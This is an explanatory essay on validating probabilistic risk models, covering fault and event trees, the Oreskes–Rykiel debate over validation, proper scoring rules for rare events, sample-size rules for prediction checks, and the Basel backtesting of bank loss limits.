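# Validating predictive models: checking predictions, checking structure, and the limits of rare-event evidence

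## What a probabilistic model claims and what validation can establish

A probabilistic model outputs a probability or a frequency, not a single predicted outcome. Examples are a weather model that gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and a nuclear operator's model that estimates how often a reactor core will be damaged. Organisations rely on these models most when they cannot wait for experience, such as before a plant opens, before a spacecraft carries a crew, or when the accident in question has never happened.

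Validation means gathering evidence that a model is good enough for a stated use. That evidence comes from prediction checks, which compare the model's outputs with observed outcomes, and structure checks, which test whether its parts, connections and assumptions match the real system. A rain forecaster can check a prediction every day, but an engineer who expects an accident once in 10,000 years of operation gets almost no prediction checks and has to decide how much to rely on structure checks instead.

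### Structure, parameters and outputs

A model's structure is the set of parts it contains and the way they connect. Its parameters are the numbers put into that structure, and its outputs follow from both. Fault trees show the division clearly. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with one unwanted event, the "top event", and works backwards to the smaller failures that could cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on the method, classes it as deductive because it works backwards in this way. The events are joined by AND gates, whose output occurs only if all their inputs occur, and OR gates, whose output occurs if any input does. The analyst first looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that are enough to cause the top event, then assigns probabilities to the basic failures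 and uses them to calculate the probability of the top event.

Take a protection system that shuts a plant down when pressure climbs too high. It has two channels, each with its own sensor and electronics, and either channel can do the job alone. Each fails on 1 demand in 100, a demand being an occasion when the plant needs the system to act. The top event, "no shutdown", sits above an AND gate with the two channel failures as inputs, so the modeller multiplies:

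0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

That product is the system's probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protection system fails when the plant calls on it. The two values of 0.01 are parameters. The AND gate is structure, and so is the decision to multiply. In full, the probability that both channels fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the chance that channel B fails on a demand on which channel A has already failed. Squaring 0.01 treats that term as equal to plain P(B), which is right only if a failure of A is no guide to the state of B. A common-cause failure, one cause that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, breaks the equality. A flood in the room that houses both cabinets would do it. Better measurement of the two parameters does nothing to repair this, because the missing thing is a connection. The same goes for missing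 parts. If both channels act on a single shut-off valve, the tree needs an OR gate near the top, and the valve forms a minimal cut set by itself. NASA (2026), in its handbook for models and simulations, accordingly advises that what a model leaves out can matter as much as what it contains.

An event tree works in the opposite direction, starting with an initiating event and branching forward at each point where a safeguard works or fails. Suppose dangerous pressure surges occur once in ten years, the protection system fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, and a relief valve behind it fails 1 time in 10. The branch where both safeguards fail has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.1 per year, or once in a million years. Analysts often use fault trees to calculate the branch probabilities and an event tree to combine them. In nuclear power, the usual result is the core damage frequency, the expected number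 of reactor core damage events per reactor-year.

### Verification, validation, tuning and calibration

These four words cause confusion because neighbouring fields use them differently. Verification, the narrowest, means showing that the calculation or code does what the modellers intended. Verifying the two-channel model would mean confirming that the gates in the software match those in the drawing and that the program multiplies the right numbers. A model that omits the flood would still pass verification, because the modellers intended to omit it.

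NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". It distinguishes conceptual validation, which concerns the model's design and abstractions, from empirical validation, which concerns the behaviour of the running model. This is close to the distinction between checking structure and checking predictions. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) makes nearly the same distinction between conceptual validity and "operational" validation. Rykiel adds that a model based on justified science can still predict poorly, and that a model can predict well even if its mechanisms are wrong.

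The NASA handbook puts verification before empirical validation because, when an unverified model disagrees with data, its builders may mistake a coding error for a design flaw. Agreement with the data may also hide errors.

Tuning is the adjustment of a model's parameters until it fits known data. Earth scientists, ecologists and NASA call this "calibration", though NASA's handbook also gives the name "tuning". Forecasters use "calibration" to mean agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days with a stated 30 per cent chance of rain. The two differ greatly as evidence, because a tuned model fits its tuning data only after someone has adjusted it to fit, while a forecaster whose probabilities match later frequencies has passed a test they could have failed. Using "tuning" for the adjustment and "calibration"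 for the agreement avoids confusing the two.

### Why a match with data does not prove a model

The best-known attack on the terms "verification" and "validation" came from the earth sciences, where the US government was using groundwater and geochemical models to assess a proposed nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of "establish as true", which is much stronger than checking code, and they accept that the purely mathematical components of a model can be verified in this sense.

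They argue that one can demonstrate the truth of a proposition only in a closed system, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. They illustrate this with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the author's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete. Models of natural systems are open because they are always incomplete in this way. Hydrologists never have the conductivity of every block of rock, they measure at one scale and model at another, and their measurements rest on further assumptions about instruments and chemistry. So when a prediction fails, they may be unable to tell whether the main hypothesis or one of these auxiliary assumptions is wrong.

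A successful prediction does not prove that a model is true. If a model implies certain data and the data turn up, inferring that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose an author always stays home to revise when it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author may have stayed home on a sunny day to finish an urgent paper.

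Several models can produce the same output. In a rival model of the protection system, each channel might fail on only 1 demand in 1,000, but one in ten of channel A's failures would bring channel B down too. Its output would be 0.001 × 0.1, which is again 1 in 10,000, so no record of whole-system failures, however long, could separate the two models. If the rival is the true one, the original modeller has overstated each channel's failure rate tenfold and understated the link between them tenfold, and the errors cancel exactly. Oreskes and colleagues regard cancellation as especially awkward because often nothing in the output reveals it.

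Some hydrologists split their data in two, tune the model on one part and "verify" it on the other. According to a textbook cited in the paper, the second comparison usually goes badly and the modeller adjusts the parameters again, so the supposed test becomes more tuning. The paper calls the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". Even a model that fits past data without this retuning may not predict the future accurately. The paper cites a review of five post-audits, studies that went back to groundwater models years later to check their forecasts. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misconceived the system or it had changed in ways they failed to anticipate. Several modellers had tuned their models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

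On this view, a model can still be confirmed to some degree. The more observations agree with the model, and the more varied they are, the more probable it is that its conception of the system is sound. The authors want modellers to report how well a model performs against particular data and to drop affirmative words. They say they have never seen a paper whose authors wrote that the data invalidated their model.

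All of this carries over to probabilistic models, except that a failure counts against them only to some degree. Oreskes and colleagues allow that a failed prediction at least shows that a model is faulty somewhere, but a probabilistic model can be correct even when an unlikely event happens. If the protection system fails within its first ten demands, that is strong evidence against the figure of 1 in 10,000, because such an early failure would have had only about 1 chance in 1,000 if the figure were right. It still does not contradict the figure. Now suppose the system gets through 100 demands without a failure. That result had a 99 per cent chance under the model, and would have had a 90 per cent chance under a more pessimistic failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The clean record therefore favours the model over the pessimistic estimate by a factor of only about 1.1, which is almost no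 support.

The argument is logically sound, but it applies to every empirical claim. The authors themselves say that no general proposition about the natural world can be certain, which is no loss to a validator who never sought certainty. The more specific points are the damaging ones. Rival structures can produce equal outputs, errors can cancel out unnoticed, and conditions can change after the model is fitted. A model can be wrong in any of these ways while its record looks good, and a validator can check for each of them.

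### The reply: acceptable for a stated purpose

Rykiel responds by defining validation as showing that a model is accurate enough for its intended application within its domain of applicability. This does not establish that the model is true, or even that it is the best available. Before any test, the modeller must state the model's purpose, the criteria it has to meet, and the context in which it will operate. The test then gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the model meets those criteria.

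Context is the item that modellers most often forget. Rykiel gives the example of a model of the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens that leaves out eruptions. Modellers could validate it for the years between eruptions, and that result would stand even though the model would be useless after an eruption. Anyone who wants to use the model in a new context has to test it again there. If it fails, it remains valid where it passed before, and its users have learned one of its limits.

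Rykiel also answers Oreskes and colleagues on the choice of words. He points out that dictionaries list "confirm", "corroborate", "verify" and "validate" as synonyms, so swapping one for another gains nothing unless someone gives it a technical meaning. If policymakers misread the technical meaning, he thinks modellers should explain it. Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993), in *Ground-water models*, had already rejected that remedy. They thought that the public hears an "aura of correctness" in "validation" whatever caveats come with it, and they urged groundwater scientists to give up both that word and "verification".

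In their notes, Oreskes and colleagues raise an objection that matters more than the dispute over vocabulary. A team at Sandia National Laboratories had proposed that a repository model need only be "adequate" for a "given purpose", namely compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues asked whether the regulations themselves were adequate. When another hydrologist suggested relaxing a performance criterion that no model could meet to something "more plausible yet still acceptable", they also asked who would decide what is plausible and acceptable. A test of whether a model suits a purpose is only as good as the purpose and the pass mark, and people with an interest in the result may set both.

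Rykiel does not fully answer this. In the approach of the 1996 paper, the modeller states the criteria and the user judges them, which at least makes the criteria explicit. NASA goes further by having the project define the acceptance criteria and a separate technical authority approve them.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Rykiel concedes that good predictions do not show a model's mechanisms to be correct, and holds that nobody can validate its theoretical component. Oreskes and colleagues concede that a model can perform well or badly against data and that good performance counts for something. Rykiel's position is stronger where the intended use lies inside the conditions of the test and users can observe the output that matters, as when an ecologist needs next season's insect numbers in a forest with thirty years of counts. The engineer with the protection system,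 however, needs the model to justify a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and a few dozen demands cannot show whether that figure is right. The engineer has to rely on the multiplication, and therefore on the model's structure, so the warnings about rival structures and cancelling errors apply.

### Stating the claim before testing it

Validation therefore begins before there are any results to check. NASA asks for a short written statement of intended use in the first phase of a model's life cycle, before anyone designs the model, and for pre-defined criteria for what will count as favourable agreement with the real system. Defining the criteria in advance matters because a modeller who chooses one after seeing the results can always find one that the model meets. Rykiel also warns that a hostile reviewer can always find a criterion that no model could meet.

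A testable claim for a probabilistic model specifies the intended use, the unit of exposure, the operational profile, and the figure and confidence required. One for the protection system might read: "Over the mix of demands this plant will produce, the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence, and the regulator will use this to decide whether to license the plant."

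The use comes first because the same error can make a model unfit for one use and leave it sound for another. People may use a model to estimate an absolute probability, rank options, or decide whether a figure falls below a threshold. Suppose the plant's owner is choosing between the two-channel system, modelled as failing on 1 demand in 10,000, and a single, better-built channel that fails on 1 in 1,000. Suppose the model of the two-channel system omits a shared power fault that disables both channels on 1 demand in 1,000. The system's true failure probability is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the model's estimate. The ranking is wrong too, since the single channel is now slightly the better choice. But if the regulator only asked whether the two-channel system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 500, the answer is yes with or without the fault. The ranking changes because the error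 affects only one of the options, whereas people often treat ranking as the less demanding use because they assume errors affect all the options alike.

Exposure is the quantity over which an event could have happened, such as hours, demands, miles or reactor-years. A failure probability is ambiguous without its unit of exposure. A probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand comes to 1 in 1,000 per year in a plant with ten demands a year, but 1 in 100,000 per year in a plant with one demand a decade.

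The operational profile is the mix of conditions that a system meets in real use, and test cases have to match it. If the 1-in-100 figure for each channel came from monthly tests in a dry, quiet control room, it applies only to those conditions. Real demands may cluster in start-ups, storms and fires. NASA's handbook lists emergency and off-design conditions, unexpected operator inputs, and even storage and transport among the scenarios for validators to consider. A model's "domain of validation" is the set of inputs over which it has compared favourably with reality, and any use outside it is extrapolation. The Sandia team argued that testing a model in conditions irrelevant to compliance wastes money and may lead to the rejection of an adequate model. Oreskes and colleagues reply that success in varied and unfamiliar settings supports the conception behind a model in a way that repeated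 success in similar settings cannot. Both points hold, so the tests that decide whether to accept the claim should follow the profile, while tests outside it can probe the model's structure.

The decision, not the model, should determine what failure probability to test for. If the regulator can accept 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the test should target that probability, even if the model predicts one ten times lower. The amount of data needed rises steeply as the target probability falls, and many projects have promised a probability too low for any affordable test to support.

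The level of confidence is the part of a claim that people most often confuse with the failure probability, but it describes the evidence about the system rather than the system itself. "Fewer than 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence" means that the evidence came from a procedure that would wrongly pass a system no better than 1 in 1,000 at most 5 times in 100. The same evidence supports a lower bound on the failure probability if the level of confidence is also lowered. A run of 1,000 demands without a failure supports "no worse than 3 in 1,000" at 95 per cent confidence, because a system that bad would survive such a run only about 1 time in 20. At 50 per cent confidence, the same run supports "no worse than 7 in 10,000". A report that quotes the second figure without the 50 per cent makes the system look about four times safer with no extra testing.

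Rykiel saw the need for a similar pairing in ecology, where modellers commonly declared a model validated after asking readers to agree that two curves looked alike. As an initial proposal, Rykiel suggests that outputs for the most important variables should fall within the 95 per cent confidence interval 75 per cent of the time, which specifies both how close the simulation must come and how often. Rykiel admits that any such convention is partly arbitrary, as is the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

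### Judging a model by the decision it serves

All of this requires at least some outcomes to compare predictions with, and analysts of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction have almost none. Lathrop and Ezell, in *Validating terrorism risk assessment models*, note that by some definitions nobody has yet observed a complete attack of this kind. They add that the adversary may be intelligent and may adapt to the defender's actions, so past frequencies, if there were any, might not hold in the future.

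Lathrop and Ezell (2016), in *Validation in the Absence of Observed Events*, draw their solution from experience with nine such models. Decision-makers, they argue, value a correlation between outputs and events only as a sign that the model will help them make good decisions. Lathrop and Ezell therefore redefine validation as testing how well a model can inform decisions about managing the risk. The tests must rest on cues available in the observable world and focus on what people can do to affect that world. The four tests are whether the model captures how an attack begins, whether it captures the sequence of events by which an attack unfolds, whether it considers scenarios that nobody anticipated, and whether it considers alternative causal chains. They also name three pitfalls they had met in practice: overconfident experts, failure to cross-reference one expert against another, and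 doubtful figures for how often attacks begin.

This takes Rykiel's principle to its limit by judging a model almost entirely against its purpose. The four tests are useful because they are specific, a reviewer can apply them today, and a model that fails one has a defect worth fixing. Lathrop and Ezell (2017), in *A systems approach to risk analysis validation for risk management*, later extended the scheme to sixteen tests, which cover the analysis from its inputs to the reporting of its results, and also whether the people affected trust it enough to act on it.

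The four tests check structure, and none compares a stated probability with a frequency. Two models could share every scenario and causal chain even if one assumed that attacks begin once a decade and the other once in a thousand years. Lathrop and Ezell know that the rate is a weak point, but no record of attacks exists from which to correct it. The definition is also somewhat circular, because whether advice was good depends partly on whether the risks were as the model estimated, which nobody can observe. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid make a related complaint about quantitative risk assessment in general. They argue that blaming bad results on bad practice, as its defenders do, helps only if reviewers have a robust way of finding the flaws in an individual assessment. A good list of tests partly meets that need, but it does not show that an assessment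 free of the listed flaws gives the right number.

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, had earlier refused to make this trade. *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) reports the panel's conclusion that nobody can validate predictive models of rare events that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". The first claim is correct if validation means a prediction check, and Lathrop and Ezell do not dispute it. The second is too sweeping, because it ignores the differences between uses. A government deciding how to divide money between terrorism and flood defence needs the absolute probability of an attack, which structure checks cannot supply. But if it has already fixed its terrorism budget and is choosing between port scanners and laboratory security, it only needs to know which prevents more harm. The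 unknown rate of attacks multiplies both sides of that comparison and cancels out, provided that guarding the ports does not divert attackers to the laboratories.

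## Scoring a model's predictions

Nobody can score a model of attacks that have never happened, but most modellers have at least some outcomes to compare with their predictions. They can run a prediction check in three steps, whose order matters: they hold back some data, freeze the model, and only then measure how well its probabilities match the held-back outcomes.

### Holding back data and freezing the model

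Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the validator sets aside cases that the modeller did not use for building or tuning, freezes the model's structure and parameters, and records the probability the model gives each case. The hydrologists who retuned their groundwater models after a poor second comparison skipped the freezing step. A modeller who changes the model after seeing the results needs fresh data for the next test.

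Passing a test is stronger evidence for a model when the test data differ more from the data used to build it. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* explains that medical researchers call it internal validation when they assess a model on the data used to build it, and external validation when they apply it to a new dataset. The new patients may come from a later year or from another hospital. Seismologists go further and collect forecasts before the test period begins, so that nobody can tune a model to the earthquakes it will be tested on. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments of this kind by the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability. One forecast for Italy divided the country into cells a tenth of a degree across and covered the years 2010 to 2014.

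### Calibration and discrimination

To check calibration, a validator can sort the cases into bands of stated probability and compare each band with how often the event happened in it, or can summarise the agreement with a line. For the line, the validator converts each stated probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits

log odds of the event = a + b × stated log odds.

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If b is 1 and a is negative, the stated probabilities are too high throughout. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. This often happens when a modeller fits a model too closely to a small dataset.

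Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out to have the event. The usual measure is the c-statistic. The validator pairs every case that had the event with every case that did not, then calculates the share of pairs in which the case with the event had the higher probability. Ties count as half. A model that ranks cases at random gets 0.5, and one that ranks them perfectly gets 1.

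A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all the probabilities from a well-calibrated model makes its calibration poor but leaves the c-statistic unchanged, because the ranking is the same. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated but has a c-statistic of 0.5. The model of the two-channel protection system gives 1 in 10,000 for every demand, so its c-statistic is also 0.5, whether or not that figure is accurate, and only calibration can be used to assess it.

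### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A score combines both qualities in one number. Write p for the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a single case,

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The validator averages either score over all the cases. A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is never above zero, and a value closer to zero is better.

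Both scores are strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005) define the term in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, this means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, and that any other statement makes it worse. The algebra is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability q but states p. The Brier score that this forecaster expects is

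q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, where the score is highest.

A score can look reasonable and still reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an employer pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 per cent and reports it has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Reporting 0 per cent raises the expected score to 0.70, so the scheme encourages forecasters to round their probabilities to 0 or 100 per cent.

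Seismologists have used an improper score, the "parimutuel gambling" score, in real experiments. Forecasters in effect bet on whether each cell will have an earthquake, and their winnings depend on how their probabilities compare with the average bet. Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is improper with three or more forecasters, and that it misleads with two if the organisers use it to rank models against a common reference. In one example with 10,000 cells, the true probability in each cell is 1 in 1,000 and the reference forecast is five times too high. A forecast of one third of the true value beats the reference by a wider margin than the true forecast does. The experimenters would have a 0.33 probability of concluding that the low forecast was better, and would almost never conclude the reverse. This happens because forecasting below the inflated reference improves the score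 in every cell without an earthquake, and nearly all cells have none.

### What rarity does to the measures

Suppose the true probability of an event is 1 in 1,000. An accurate forecaster says so, while a low forecaster says 1 in 10,000. When the event happens, the accurate forecaster scores ln 0.001 = −6.91 and the low forecaster ln 0.0001 = −9.21, a difference of 2.30. When it does not happen, the low forecaster is ahead by ln 0.9999 − ln 0.999, or 0.0009. The accurate forecaster's expected gain per case is therefore

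0.001 × 2.3026 − 0.999 × 0.0009005 = 0.0014,

which comes to about 1.4 nats over 1,000 cases. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. A gain of 1.4 nats means that the outcomes were about four times as probable under the accurate forecast as under the low one.

A proper score guarantees the right ranking only on average, and with rare events it can take many cases for the better forecaster to come out ahead reliably. Suppose an event has probability 0.001, and one forecaster gives that probability while another gives 0.0001. The chance that 1,000 cases contain no event is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 0.37, and the low forecaster then finishes 0.9 nats ahead on the logarithmic score, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. The low forecaster still comes out ahead about 4 per cent of the time with 5,000 cases and about 1 per cent of the time with 10,000.

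Smaller errors take even longer to detect. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of the true figure, 1 in 1,000, with a forecast of one third of that over 10,000 cells. They favoured one forecast only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. Under the Brier score, this test favoured the true forecast 21 per cent of the time and was inconclusive the other 79 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, it favoured the true forecast 30 per cent of the time.

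The two scores also differ in how they treat rare events. The expected Brier penalty for an error depends only on its absolute size, and near zero every error is small in absolute terms. For an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance, a forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.001, compared with 0.000999 for the accurate forecast. When the true probability is 1 in 10, a forecast of 0 gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 4. *The problem with the Brier score* uses this example to argue that the score cannot be trusted to choose between two forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0 scores minus infinity if the event happens. For this reason, *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes the logarithmic score as better suited to rare events.

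Because of that sensitivity, a few surprising cases can dominate the total. Serafini and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an alarm system, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. A validator of a safety model should normally use the logarithmic score, since confusing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 10,000 is the error that matters.

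Calibration and discrimination are also hard to measure when events are rare. If a model correctly assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each of 10,000 cases, the expected number of events is 10, but the actual number will fall between 5 and 16 about 94 per cent of the time. The observed frequency can therefore be half the true one. With a single event, the c-statistic depends entirely on where the model ranked that case. With nine events, a model that ranks cases at random still reaches 0.6 or more about one time in seven.

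### How many events a check needs

The most common advice is to collect at least 100 events and 100 non-events. An influential source is a simulation study, *Sample size considerations for external validation studies of prediction models*. It used a model that predicts whether the lymph nodes left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer contain only benign tissue, in which case surgery is unnecessary. The data covered 544 patients, of whom 45 per cent had benign tissue. The researchers drew artificial patients from this group and generated their outcomes from altered probabilities, so they knew exactly how wrong the model was.

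In one scenario the model's predicted odds were 1.5 times the true odds, a moderate error that turns a true probability of 50 per cent into a prediction of 60 per cent. A test of the calibration intercept detected this error in 37 per cent of samples of 100 patients (about 38 events), 64 per cent of samples of 200 (about 76 events) and 96 per cent of samples of 500 (about 190 events). When the predicted odds were twice the true odds, the test detected the error in 80, 98 and 100 per cent of samples of those sizes. Predictions that were too extreme were harder to detect. For a calibration slope of 0.8, which the researchers regard as typical, an 80 per cent chance of detection required 882 patients and 397 events. The rule of 100 is therefore a minimum for detecting substantial errors.

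The number of events in a validation sample matters much more than the number of patients. To have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in the c-statistic from 0.83 to 0.73, a validator needed 200 patients if 40 per cent of them had the event, but 886 if only 10 per cent did. The two samples contained nearly the same number of events, 80 and 89. The simulations also showed that a raw Brier score can mislead. In a group where only 10 per cent of patients had benign tissue, the model discriminated less well than before, yet its Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.08 because the outcome was rarer. Validators should compare scores only between models tested on the same cases.

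If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, observing 100 events takes about 100,000 cases. For the protection system, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand and ten demands a year, it would take 100,000 years. The rule is too strict here, because the engineer cares less about a 1.5-fold error than about a tenfold one. The contest between the two forecasters suggests that about ten expected events are enough to expose a tenfold understatement, but even that would take 10,000 years. A record without failures puts an upper limit on the probability, but the limit is loose unless the record is very long.

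Later work has mostly recommended larger samples. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly sampled a large real dataset to test six published models, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend replacing such rules with a calculation for each model. Researchers specify how common they expect the event to be, how well they expect the model to perform, how they expect its predicted probabilities to be distributed, and how narrow a confidence interval they need for each performance measure. They then calculate the sample size needed for each measure and use the largest.

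For a model that predicts whether patients admitted to hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, the calculation showed that 347 patients were needed to estimate the c-statistic, but 949, with 408 events, to estimate the calibration slope. Narrowing the slope's confidence interval from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would take 2,137 patients. Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 validation studies of this model with 100 patients each, assuming its probabilities were exactly right. Among patients whose predicted risk was below 5 per cent, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30 per cent across the estimated calibration curves, so a researcher with one of these samples could easily reject a model whose probabilities were correct.

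Researchers have been slow to adopt the tailored calculation. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain*, a clinical study from 2026, still used the rule of 100 to set its external sample at 400 patients, on the assumption that a quarter of them would have pain. The tailored calculation is better because researchers have to state in advance what the test must be able to detect. For earthquake forecasts, Serafini and colleagues similarly recommend simulating the experiment before looking at any observations, to see whether the expected amount of data could separate the competing forecasts.

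### Judging forecasts only by the disasters

With so few events, a model's predictions cannot be judged only on the cases in which something happened, though public discussion commonly judges them that way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. According to Serafini and colleagues, the probability of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 in the area, calculated in the days before, was around 1 in 1,000, and one earthquake cannot show that this estimate was too low.

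*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on the cases where the event happened rewards exaggeration. Suppose an alarmist always gives a 1-in-1,000 event a 50 per cent chance. When the event happens, the alarmist's log score is −0.69 and the accurate forecaster's is −6.91, so anyone who looks only at those cases will prefer the alarmist. Over 1,000 cases including one event, however, the alarmist finishes about 685 nats behind. Forecasters who know they will be judged only on the events must choose between giving their honest opinion and protecting their reputation, which is the dilemma of the title.

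The paper demonstrates this with a quantity that can take any value. A "perfect" forecaster predicts the mean of the distribution that each observation comes from, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over 10,000 observations, the perfect forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5 per cent of observations, however, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Using a proper score does not prevent this, because the score is no longer proper when it is restricted to those observations. If only outcomes above a threshold count, forecasters score best by putting all their probability above the threshold, whatever they believe.

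Economic forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters could change over time predicted both quantities best. When they kept only the roughly 10 per cent of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation, that model did worse than the simple baseline. In those quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is absurd. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the everyday example of a shop that runs out of strawberries at midday, where staff ask whether the forecast predicted the shortage. Even a calibrated forecast looks too low when it is judged only on days when stock ran out.

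A validator can safely select cases by their forecast, because the model made those forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, the validator can check how often the event happened in all the cases where the model gave it a probability above 1 per cent.

For quantities such as flood heights or trading losses, a validator can also use a weighted score, which emphasises extremes without discarding the ordinary cases. One starts from the fact that a forecast of a river's peak level implies a probability for every threshold: that the peak will stay below three metres, below four, and so on. Write F(z) for the stated probability of a peak at or below z, and y for the peak that occurred. The threshold-weighted score is

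∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the peak was at or below z and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for each threshold, added up with weights w(z) that the validator chooses in advance. If the weight is 1 above five metres and 0 below, only the forecasts about high floods count, but a year with a peak of two metres still enters the score, and a forecaster who gave a high chance of six metres that year pays for it. An alternative is the censored likelihood score. When the peak exceeds five metres, it uses the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster gave to that exact level. Otherwise it uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to staying at or below five metres. In the demonstration with the extremist, both scores put the perfect forecaster back on top.

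These weighted scores remove the reward for exaggeration, but they do not add information about which forecast is better. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, statistical tests based on weighted scores generally detected the better forecast no more reliably than tests based on ordinary scores. If the threshold is so high that no observation exceeds it, the forecaster who gave the extreme region the smaller probability automatically scores better, just as the forecaster who gave the lower probability does when 1,000 cases pass without an event. For a yes-or-no event such as a failure on demand, scoring every demand is a simpler way to remove the reward for exaggeration.

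### The bank's daily loss limit

Banks run a prediction check of this kind continuously because regulators require it. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, a bank's risk model produces a loss threshold each day that trading losses should exceed on only 1 day in 100. The bank compares this threshold with its actual results and with the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged, because the model describes those positions. Supervisors count the breaches in each comparison over the latest 250 trading days and use the higher count.

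A correct model should produce 2.5 breaches on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways of choosing k days out of 250. Adding the terms for 0 to 4 breaches gives 89.2 per cent, so a correct model shows five or more breaches 10.8 per cent of the time. If the true breach rate is 2 per cent, twice what it should be, the same calculation with 0.02 and 0.98 gives four or fewer breaches 43.9 per cent of the time. A supervisor who rejected models at five breaches would fail about one good model in nine and pass nearly half of the models with double the proper breach rate.

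Moving the cut-off only exchanges one error for the other, as the figures in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show:

| Reject at this many breaches | Correct model rejected | Model with 2% breach rate accepted | Model with 3% breach rate accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

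If losses follow a normal distribution, the correct limit, which is breached 1 per cent of the time, is nearly 25 per cent higher than a limit breached 3 per cent of the time. Since no single cut-off works, the Committee uses three zones. Up to four breaches is green and has no consequences. Five to nine is amber and generally raises the bank's capital requirement in steps. Ten or more is red, and the supervisor raises the requirement further or may forbid use of the model.

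A longer record would separate the models better. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 16 breaches would wrongly reject a correct model about 5 per cent of the time and wrongly accept the 2 per cent model about 15 per cent of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and the bank's positions, its model and the markets will have changed in that time. The days are not fully independent either. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which introduced the test, warned that a sudden change in the markets can cause several breaches in quick succession, all for the same reason.

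The test also depends on losses exceeding the limit fairly often. If the bank set a limit that losses should exceed on only 1 day in 1,000, a correct model would show no breach in 250 days 78 per cent of the time. A model with twice the proper breach rate would show none 61 per cent of the time, so supervisors could learn very little from a year without breaches.

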